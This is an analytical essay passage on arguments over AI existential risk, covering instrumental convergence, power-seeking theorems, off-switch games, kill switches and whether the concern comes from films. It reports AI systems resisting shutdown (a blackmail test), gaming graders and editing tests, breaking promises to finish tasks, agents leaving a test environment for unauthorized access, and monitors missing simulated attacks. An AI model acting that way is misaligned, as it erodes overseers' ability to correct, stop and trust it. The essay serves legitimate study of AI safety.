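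Russell described a toy model in which a robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human would switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better for any *p* above zero, although nothing in the model represents hatred, pride or fear of death.

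LeCun replied that the robot's interest in survival disappears once it has delivered the coffee, and that only an "unbelievably stupid" designer would leave out safeguards. If the safeguard is, for example, a penalty *c* for pressing the button, pressing is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the human alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. LeCun is right that one extra term repairs this model.

The dispute then turned to whether designers can think of every term they need. Zador suggested that an all-powerful robot would not have to kill anyone, since it could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for pressing the button would not prevent that outcome. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes Russell's general point that if an objective covers only some of what matters,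 a system that optimizes it will often push the rest to extreme values.

LeCun offered his employer, Facebook, as an example of correction. It had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both positions, since competent engineers chose a bad objective for a powerful system but were able to replace it when they saw the results. Whether people could still do that with a system more capable than themselves depends on its corrigibility rather than on whether it has human-like ambition.

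LeCun also expected a specialized machine to defeat a rogue general one if both had similar computing power. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, understood Russell's worry to be that such a defender would be armed and might also be misaligned. LeCun thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, and cited the lack of dominance among orangutans as evidence. But the way people pursue money suggests that instrumental goals can be strong, since people spend whole careers earning it without having evolved an instinct for it.

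Both sides exaggerated at times. Russell told *Vanity Fair* that a robot with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself and will kill a person who threatens it, but his model shows this only for a robot that cares about nothing except coffee and has a button that works. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in the interview, but in the passage LeCun quoted, Russell said only that people had explained the point to him "in very simple terms". By the time Bengio summarized the debate, nobody was defending the view that robots would crave power. Bengio wrote that the real disagreement was about how likely people are to solve misalignment and how much risk to accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of success, but Russell would not be.

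### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Russell picked the coffee robot's one goal, but proponents need a result about many goals. A small example shows how they get one. Suppose a system can either let its operators shut it down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and choose among outcomes B, C and D. Its goal concerns only which outcome occurs, not whether it is on or off. Nobody knows that goal, so we assign each outcome a random value, drawn independently from the same range.

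1. Each of the four outcomes has a 1/4 chance of getting the highest value.
2. The system prefers shutdown only if A has the highest value, which happens one time in four.
3. Three times in four, its favorite is B, C or D, and it must stay on to reach it.

Suppose a running system can reach *n* outcomes, a system that is off can reach only one, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is then best with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 90% when *n* is 9 and 99% when *n* is 99. Counting arrangements gives the same answer. When *n* is 3, four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest value in 6 of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or 75%.

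Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved general theorems of this kind for Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could obtain across many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one final state can expect 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose between two such states can expect 2/3.

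The researchers model shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, and assume the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited time. They then take any reward function and rearrange which states get which rewards, much like the 24 arrangements above. At least as many of the rearrangements favor avoiding shutdown as favor accepting it, and the reverse does not hold if the agent has two or more other states where it could remain. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a player caught by the ghosts is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a living player has thousands of other possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most have nothing to do with the game's normal score.

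The theorems have limits, several of which Turner and colleagues state themselves:

- They count every rearrangement equally, but designers don't choose goals at random. They usually try to specify a good one.
- They describe agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can fully observe, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to a wide range of other decision procedures.
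- They don't show when an agent that seeks power will take it away from anyone else.

Engineers use a reward function to adjust a system during training. In his later *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner calls it a misconception to treat that function as the goal the system ends up with. A theorem about most reward functions therefore doesn't directly describe most trained systems.

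The theorems do count against Pinker on one point, since Turner and colleagues built no primate psychology into their agents and most reward functions still favored keeping options open.

### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

Some philosophers accept part of this but think little follows from it. According to Tarsney, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Gallow's result as biases, not guarantees. An agent with random desires is biased toward preserving those desires and toward choices that leave it more choices later. The second bias sounds much like keeping options open, so Gallow and Turner may disagree more about the strength of the tendency than about its existence.

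The strength of a system's preference matters, and the one-in-four calculation ignores it. If B is worth 0.81 and A is worth 0.80, the system prefers to stay on, but a tiny penalty for resisting its operators would reverse that preference. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of convergence but concedes that an incentive of unknown size is not enough to predict what a system will do.

Tarsney tries to identify what is true in the thesis. He imagines an agent with a randomly generated goal that always chooses the option with the highest expected value, and concludes that power is a convergent goal for it. But he also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goal. For instance, a large budget and a large staff may each open possibilities that the other does not. He thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or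 nearly absolute power. The example of the four outcomes suggests why. If a running system could also bring about A later without losing anything, staying on would never be worse, whatever its goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he questioned whether agents will pursue power just because it is useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The AI risk argument needs an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

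Thorstad is right that the fourth step can't support the conclusion alone. But the incentive remains in his bank example, where he has a reason to want the money and stronger reasons not to steal it. Whether an AI would have such reasons depends on the goals it acquires in training, which the argument's third step covers.

Thorstad disputes that step. He grants that some misalignment is likely, but notes that a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is also misaligned. A catastrophe would require a system that gives the disempowerment of humanity far too little weight, or that values something else enough to outweigh it. The known failures look small by comparison. One simulated agent that earned rewards for seeing few dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure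 cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

That answer is evidence against the idea that an AI would be too literal to see the problem. It is weaker evidence of the AI's motives, because a system that had only learned which answer people approve of would give the same one.

### Would a single-minded machine be stupid?

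Pinker's second point resembles Thorstad's. In the Popular Science excerpt and again in 2019, he calls stories like that of Midas self-refuting because they require a brilliant machine that misunderstands a simple wish, and people clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. He writes that the ability to choose an action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is not an add ..." but intelligence itself. If he is right, a system that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level is not very intelligent.

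This is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Skill at balancing goals applies to the goals a system already has. A chess program weighs material against king safety better than any person can, but gives no weight to its opponent's feelings. If a dam controller's goals don't include the town's safety, greater skill at balancing won't add it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* makes the same point with paperclips: a highly intelligent system need not conclude that making them is a waste of its talents, because it uses its intelligence to pursue its goals, not to judge whether they are worth having.

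Pinker can still object to the argument, because the orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) offers counterexamples to a strong form of the thesis, but these depend on the system's environment and don't affect a weaker form. Pinker could also replace his claim about what intelligence is with the engineering claim that the training which makes a system capable will usually teach it to respect many human goals at once. That is a legitimate objection to the third step, and evidence could support it.

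Pinker's remark about foolish designers is legitimate too. To support it, he quotes Russell's observation that civil engineers don't talk about "building bridges that don't fall down" because they just call it building bridges. Pinker presents this as a description of how engineers will treat AI, but Russell thinks they currently do the opposite. When a participant in the 2019 exchange asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values, Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time."

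The charge of alpha-male psychology does worse under the test for rebuttals. In 2015 Pinker attributed the view to unnamed "techno-prophets". In 2018 he named Musk and Hawking as people who take the "Robopocalypse" seriously, and traced the idea to a "Nietzschean will to power". Hawking had explained in 2015 that a system with almost any goal would seek survival and resources in order to achieve it. The charge is a straw man when used to answer Hawking, Bostrom or Russell, because the AI risk argument doesn't need AI to have human-like ambition.

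Pinker came close to the real issue in 2015, when he asked whether an AI would deliberately disable its safeguards. "Why would it want to?" he wrote. Instrumental convergence is an answer to that question, since safeguards can get in the way of a goal. By 2018 he was discussing two fears, that machines would crave domination and that they would carry out orders too literally. Neither covers a system that deliberately takes power because power is useful for some other goal.

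Pinker also wrongly said in 2018 that the worry about literal-minded machines arose after evil robots had become "too kitschy to take seriously". The mathematician Norbert Wiener, whom Pinker quotes in a 2019 essay, had raised that worry in a book of the early 1950s, which compared a learning machine to a djinn that need not decide as people would.

Zador and LeCun's article is better described as a weak man. It opens with HAL and Skynet, says that the prospect of power-hungry robots "seems to worry people most", and refutes that fear reasonably well. It then concludes that an accidental takeover is unlikely in general, without mentioning instrumental goals. LeCun does know the argument about instrumental goals, since he stated it accurately and replied to it in the online exchange, but the article includes neither the argument nor his reply.

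### A motive that came from training

Zador and LeCun assume that an AI will have the goals people set for it. A study of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gives a reason to doubt this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, teaches a model to care about the score. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

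The question is hard to answer by watching a model work. As long as the grader, the automated process that gives the scores, rewards what the developers intend, a model that tries to please the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to please the developers. The researchers therefore separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. They generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers. In one set, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another. In a second set, the preferences were the other way around.
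2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents described what the grader and the users liked, never how an AI behaved, so the model could not simply copy an example.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If the code followed the grader's supposed taste in both cases, the model was siding with the grader.

They did this with four snapshots from a single o3 training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against fictional European laws. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong in some evaluations and uncertain in others.

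Code style is trivial, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then got a coding task it could complete by breaking that promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
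|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any of the documents. The striking result is therefore how honest it became once it believed honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in another test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In an open model from OpenAI, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points to 86 with this training. In a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

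The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and fine-tuning on false documents may have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't notice. The evidence still counts against the claim that machines have only the motives engineers give them. Training produced o3's focus on its grader, because paying attention to the grader helps a model score well on many different tasks. OpenAI did not intend this, and o3 did not inherit it from any ancestor. Training also selects for success, somewhat as evolution does, so the absence of natural selection is less reassuring than Zador and LeCun suggest.

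Breaking a promise to finish some code is very different from seeking power. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. The second kind would be an example of instrumental convergence, but they can't tell the two apart with their method.

The result is also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because it shows that good behavior in a test doesn't always reveal a model's priorities. The late snapshot of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it thought the grader valued honesty. GPT-4o is a different model, though, and its safety training may have made its answer more reliable.

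### Motives borrowed from human text

Pinker, Zador and LeCun wrote before most people had used a language model. These models did not evolve, but they learn from an enormous amount of text by people who did, much of it about survival, rivalry and revenge. They can therefore pick up something like human ambition by imitation, even if no engineer intended it. Experiments on emergent misalignment showed how easily further training can bring out a villainous persona that a model has learned from its training text.

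Training on human text also complicates the proponents' case. MIRI called the fear of megalomaniac machines anthropomorphism, but a model that learns to imitate people could learn to behave like a megalomaniac. The same text is also full of kindness, law and conscience, so a language model's goals are very unlike goals drawn at random. Thorstad relies on this when he argues that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to fix on a single absurd aim.

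Imitation and instrumental reasoning can produce the same behavior. A model may output a request not to be switched off because its reasoning led to the conclusion that it couldn't otherwise finish its task, or because it is imitating a character in a similar scene from a novel. Removing such scenes from the training text might reduce the imitation, but a system could still arrive at self-preservation by reasoning without them.

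## Could people simply unplug a dangerous AI?

Even a system with a strong reason to keep running can't do lasting harm if people switch it off in time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, considered this remedy. He imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but still thought the new danger was a reason for anxiety.

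Later critics have been more confident. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, was asked about superintelligence at a conference in Stockholm and replied, "don't you think the humans would notice this, and start turning off the computers?" Gizmodo's *This is What Eric Schmidt Thinks About AI Fears* quotes more of his answer, in which he considered the obvious objection that the AI would move to other computers while people raced to turn them off, and dismissed that scene as a movie. President Trump made a similar claim in 2026. He said people would always have something to stop a robot they disliked ("We'll have a little gear. Boom."), according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

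Schmidt's question assumes that people would notice the danger in time, be able to switch the system off, and choose to do so. A shutdown requires all three. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the shutdown would succeed about 73% of the time. The same multiplication that lowers Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe with each premise lowers the chance of a shutdown here, which weakens the critic's argument.

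In 2016 Schmidt's reason not to worry was that people could unplug AI, but by 2023 he was calling it an existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues note that he was thinking more of malicious use than of superintelligence. In December 2024 he told ABC News that once a system can improve itself, "we need to seriously think about unplugging it", as Confino (2024) reports in *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*. When the interviewer asked whether such a system could counter the attempt, Schmidt replied that "in theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug", according to Futurism. At another event, Futurism reported, he predicted that self-improving AI would no longer "have to listen to us".

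### The checkpoints argument

Swoboda and colleagues combined several popular rebuttals, Schmidt's among them, into what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. They present it as a plausible reconstruction and don't attribute the whole of it to any one critic:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the system at all, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction or biological warfare, and being able to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
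3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to prevent or reduce the danger.

The conclusion is that people can prevent an existential threat from superintelligence by making the right decisions along the way.

In a 2019 passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote, Pinker grants that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and gives a simple remedy: "don't build one." Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, computer chips and data centers, and would therefore try to preserve humanity, which would be "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". In their view, it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and people could change their minds at many points on the way to one. They accepted that an AI in control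 of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, and wanted people to stop governments from building such weapons.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. A system that greatly exceeds people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, sway public opinion and break into military networks, so it wouldn't need anyone to give it resources or weapons. It could also prepare for a shutdown, for instance by keeping copies of itself elsewhere or becoming so entangled with power grids and banks that turning it off would disrupt society.

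This reply answers the unplugging argument better than it answers the point about dependence. Money and persuasion might get people to build power stations and chip factories, but the system would still need those people. Richards and his co-authors could say that this gives it a reason to keep them alive. That reason would last only until machines could do the work. Even before then, the system's need for people wouldn't leave them in charge, since an employer can depend on workers without letting them run the company. Dependence is a good objection to forecasts of sudden extinction, but a weaker one to the permanent loss of human power that Carlsmith describes.

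Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognize that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it agrees not to. They doubt that either condition would be met. AI models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading explanations. As for agreement, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in AI development in a 2023 open letter, no leading lab joined.

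People can also take false comfort from the number of checkpoints, because a threat that passes one is more likely to pass the others. A system that hides its aims at one checkpoint will probably hide them at the next, and a government that ignores one warning for the sake of economic growth has the same motive to ignore another. If each of five checkpoints had an even chance of stopping a threat, the threat would pass all five about 3% of the time only if those chances were independent.

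### Would people notice in time?

Some people expect plenty of warning. They argue that AI systems will probably fail in less serious ways before they cause extinction, and that people will presumably learn from the smaller failures. In a survey of skeptical arguments, Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote this argument from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, and answer that nobody knows how quickly AI will advance or how it will fail. They compare waiting for the first failures to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already burning.

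A smaller failure did happen in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and gained unauthorized access to a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Giella (2026) recounts in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. OpenAI then overhauled its procedures. Axios describes a monitoring AI that follows the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything that looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The episode fits Shah's expectation, since a company learned from a failure that killed nobody. But the security team did not get that warning at the time, and the agents reached Hugging Face before anyone stopped them.

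Anthropic has published results from tests of its own monitoring, connected with its model Claude Opus 4.6. It ran 40 simulated attacks past the monitors ten times each. The monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. Anthropic designed the attacks specially for the test, so the results don't measure how often a real model would escape notice, but they do show that a company can miss attacks even when it is monitoring for them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed.

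People may also notice the damage without knowing its source. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of the US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. A president who believes that a foreign government launched the attack has no reason to look for an AI to unplug.

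Speed is another difficulty. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if a system becomes powerful fast enough, even people who see the danger will have no time to turn it off.

### Would a system let people switch it off?

Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that one of its models attempted blackmail in a test after learning it would be shut down, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*.

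Proponents had been working on the problem for a decade by then. In 2015 Yudkowsky and three co-authors tried to adjust a system's goal so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a system indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a system has no incentive to resist shutdown, but also none to keep the switch working.

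The following year, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford studied how to interrupt a learning system without spoiling what it learns. They found conditions under which some learning methods end up with the same behavior as if nobody had interfered. Google owned DeepMind, so scientists within the company were studying how to make sure people could turn the computers off while Schmidt was telling an audience that people would simply do so. HotHardware's *Google's Schmidt Claims Fears Of Killer Skynet AI Wiping Out Humans* reported his remark and mentioned the research.

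Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who include Russell, asked when a machine would have a positive reason to leave its switch alone. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the person in charge.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

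The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks a planned action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a person who judges correctly will allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot does better by leaving its off switch alone, because the person's decision supplies information that the robot lacks.

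That benefit depends on the robot being uncertain about the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, it learns nothing by waiting for the person's decision. If the person also wrongly blocks one good action in ten, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. The table shows the results for different degrees of confidence. In the last column, the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad.

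| The robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting for a person who is always right | Waiting for a person who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The robot that is 80% confident will defer even to a fallible person, but the one that is 99% confident will not. The incentive to defer also weakens as the person's judgment gets worse. At 80% confidence, the robot should stop deferring once the person is wrong more than one time in three. Sometimes it is right for the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

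The reassuring part of the result rests on strong assumptions. The most important is that the robot wants what is best for the person. Russell's coffee robot, which values only coffee, has nothing to learn from a human decision and therefore no reason to wait for one. The person must also use the switch with some judgment. If people pressed it at random, the robot would have no reason to preserve it. The result also assumes that the robot makes only one decision, that it carries out exactly the action it proposed, and that the person is its only source of information. If it had another source, the robot might disable the switch, use that source to find out whether the action is good, and decide for itself.

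To study human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later described such assumptions as typically unrealistic and worked out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

Engineers can't solve the problem by making a machine as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a machine with no idea what they want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduces the value of the robot's work, and that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. A company under commercial pressure would therefore be tempted to build a more confident machine.

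The game partly supports LeCun, who told Russell that designers could build in safeguards, because the machine in it has no incentive to resist shutdown. But the machine defers only because its designers gave it the right aim and the right amount of uncertainty. Training may fail to produce either one. This is the problem in the third step of the AI risk argument.

### Switching off every copy

People can switch off the AI systems that exist today. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it. In 2026 Bill Gates told NBC News that AI systems are "not yet at the point where they autonomously grab computers" and escape shutdown, Giella reports. That year's incidents are consistent with his claim.

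There is no single plug to pull because powerful systems run on many computers at once, as Axios points out. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a scenario in which an engineer at OpenAI discovers that GPT-4 is secretly preparing to copy itself across the internet. The company would have to turn off ChatGPT and several services through which other businesses use the model, across multiple data centers. This would take a lot of work, but it could be done while one company controlled every copy. It would be much harder if the developer had released the model for anyone to download, because the developer can't turn off other people's copies.

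Some organizations are trying to make shutdown easier. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid license. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate.

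A system that had already spread around the world would be a different problem. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examined three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice:

- The military could explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land at high strength would take about 150 explosions. Buildings would shield many computers, ordinary people would lose electricity, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for an attack.
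- The government could try to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. But the network has few central points of failure, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of it quickly enough. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet themselves.
- Specialized AI programs could hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer thinks this relatively more likely to work, but the programs are speculative, and one powerful enough to win might also escape control.

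Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. The paper is strong evidence against the idea that somebody could always pull the plug, but it assumes a worst case in which the AI is, or soon will be, all over the world and can survive without human maintainers. Such an AI no longer has the dependence on people that Richards and his co-authors rely on. The paper also leaves out local measures. Vermeer writes that where authorities can identify specific targets, they would probably do better with something less destructive, such as cutting the power to a group of data centers. That is unplugging in the ordinary sense, and RAND's analysis gives no reason to think it would fail against a system that is still in one place.

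### Would people choose to do it?

People often put off a disruptive precaution until it is too late. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes a rocket left outdoors as a storm approached. Moving it inside would have caused a long delay, so the managers kept persuading themselves that the forecast was acceptable. By the time a hurricane was clearly on its way, they could no longer move the rocket. A company with a suspicious AI system would face a similar choice between the certain disruption of turning it off and an uncertain danger.

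Shutting down an AI system becomes more disruptive as more people come to rely on it. Aguirre, in *Couldn’t we just turn AGI off*, suggests that people may one day be no more able to turn off their AI systems than social media or the internet. This could happen without the AI scheming, because hospitals, banks and governments could make a system indispensable simply by using it.

Competition also makes it harder to decide to shut an AI down. *Can't we just unplug it?* asks who "we" are and how we would agree. A company that shuts down its best model alone loses customers to its competitors. Governments face a similar problem with rival governments, and a shutdown order from Washington would not reach a copy running in another country.

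American politicians have begun to argue about who should decide when to shut down an AI. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as an AI model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to Rozen's *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (2026). In September the Senate blocked a separate bill from the Republican John Kennedy that would have required a shutdown mechanism. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026),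 Frazier and Lisa Klaassen object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

### When the rebuttal is fair

The fifth step of the AI risk argument would fail if people could be counted on to stop a dangerous system. Critics can therefore fairly argue that people would unplug it. Denying that machines would feel hatred or vanity doesn't address the argument, because it doesn't depend on either. A critic who gives reasons to expect that people will notice the danger, act and succeed is answering the argument that proponents make.

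Schmidt's 2016 remark is not a straw man on this point. He was responding to the fears of Hawking and Musk, and he described an AI that moves between computers to avoid shutdown, which is similar to one that proponents worry about. His mistake was to call the scenario a movie without explaining why it couldn't happen. He also said that the state of the earth did not "currently" support it, which was true in 2016 but did not address future systems.

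The rebuttal is a straw man when a critic suggests that proponents have forgotten about the off switch. Omohundro, Yudkowsky and Russell all wrote about it, and many proponents want to keep it working. Trump's remark about the little gear doesn't respond to anyone's argument, so it is better described as an unsupported prediction.

Gates's remark is harder to judge. He added that the kill-switch debate "shows how nontechnical various people are", because nobody has yet lost the ability to shut AI down. If he meant the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, they had not claimed that anybody had. Lieu did say that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention", but the bill would require developers to maintain the ability to shut AI down, which implies that they still have it. Gates was not dismissing the AI risk argument as a whole, since he signed the 2023 statement on extinction and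 wants mandatory monitoring.

Pinker's "Doomsday Computer" is a straw man to the extent that it is malevolent, for the same reason that Shermer's evil superintelligence is. Pinker's advice not to build one is sound, and *Can't we just unplug it?* similarly recommends that people avoid building systems they can't unplug. But this advice is reassuring only if people follow it, and no lab accepted the pause that the open letter proposed in 2023.

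Richards and his co-authors give the most serious version of the rebuttal, because they name specific things that would have to exist before an AI could do without people. Swoboda and colleagues reply largely by appealing to the definition of superintelligence, which implies that the system would find a way past each obstacle. A skeptic can reasonably ask for more, such as an account of how a real system would get electricity, chips and repairs while people were trying to stop it.

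## Does the concern come from films?

Eric Schmidt dismissed the idea of an AI escaping from one computer to another as a movie, which is a common reply to the AI risk argument. In The Patriot Post's *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2026), the columnist Rich Lowry responds to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that the rush to develop AI was "gambling with our lives". Lowry begins with Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, and likens a sudden explosion of machine intelligence to Skynet becoming self-aware. He grants that science fiction is sometimes prescient, but tells readers they are not living in the film's plot.

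*Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes the technology critic Paris Marx, who has called apocalyptic scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves AI companies. In the newsletter *Disconnect*, Marx contrasts the effects of AI on workers with "this bullshit about human-like computers enslaving us". On the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Alex Hanna read out a comment from a listener who called *AI 2027* some of the worst fan fiction they had ever read. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI advances very quickly and may wipe out humanity.

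Saying that concern about AI comes from films can mean that films gave people the idea, that nothing else supports it, or that the scenario resembles a film. These claims need separate answers. A belief that came from a film can still be true, and a well-supported forecast can resemble a film.

### The idea before the films

The fear that machines will displace people is older than cinema. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler argued that machines were developing much faster than animals and plants, and that people were creating their own successors. He thought it was only a question of time before machines held "the real supremacy over the world". He expected them to have "no evil passions" and no ambition. They would treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because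 they would need someone to feed and repair them.

Butler therefore expected people to lose control to machines that had neither malice nor ambition, the motives that critics accuse proponents of taking from fiction. But his letter contains only part of the AI risk argument, since Butler doesn't mention machines with unintended goals. It is also hard to tell how serious he was. He imagined people longing for a "fertile union between two steam engines", and ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

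In a 1951 talk titled "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip people, and that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

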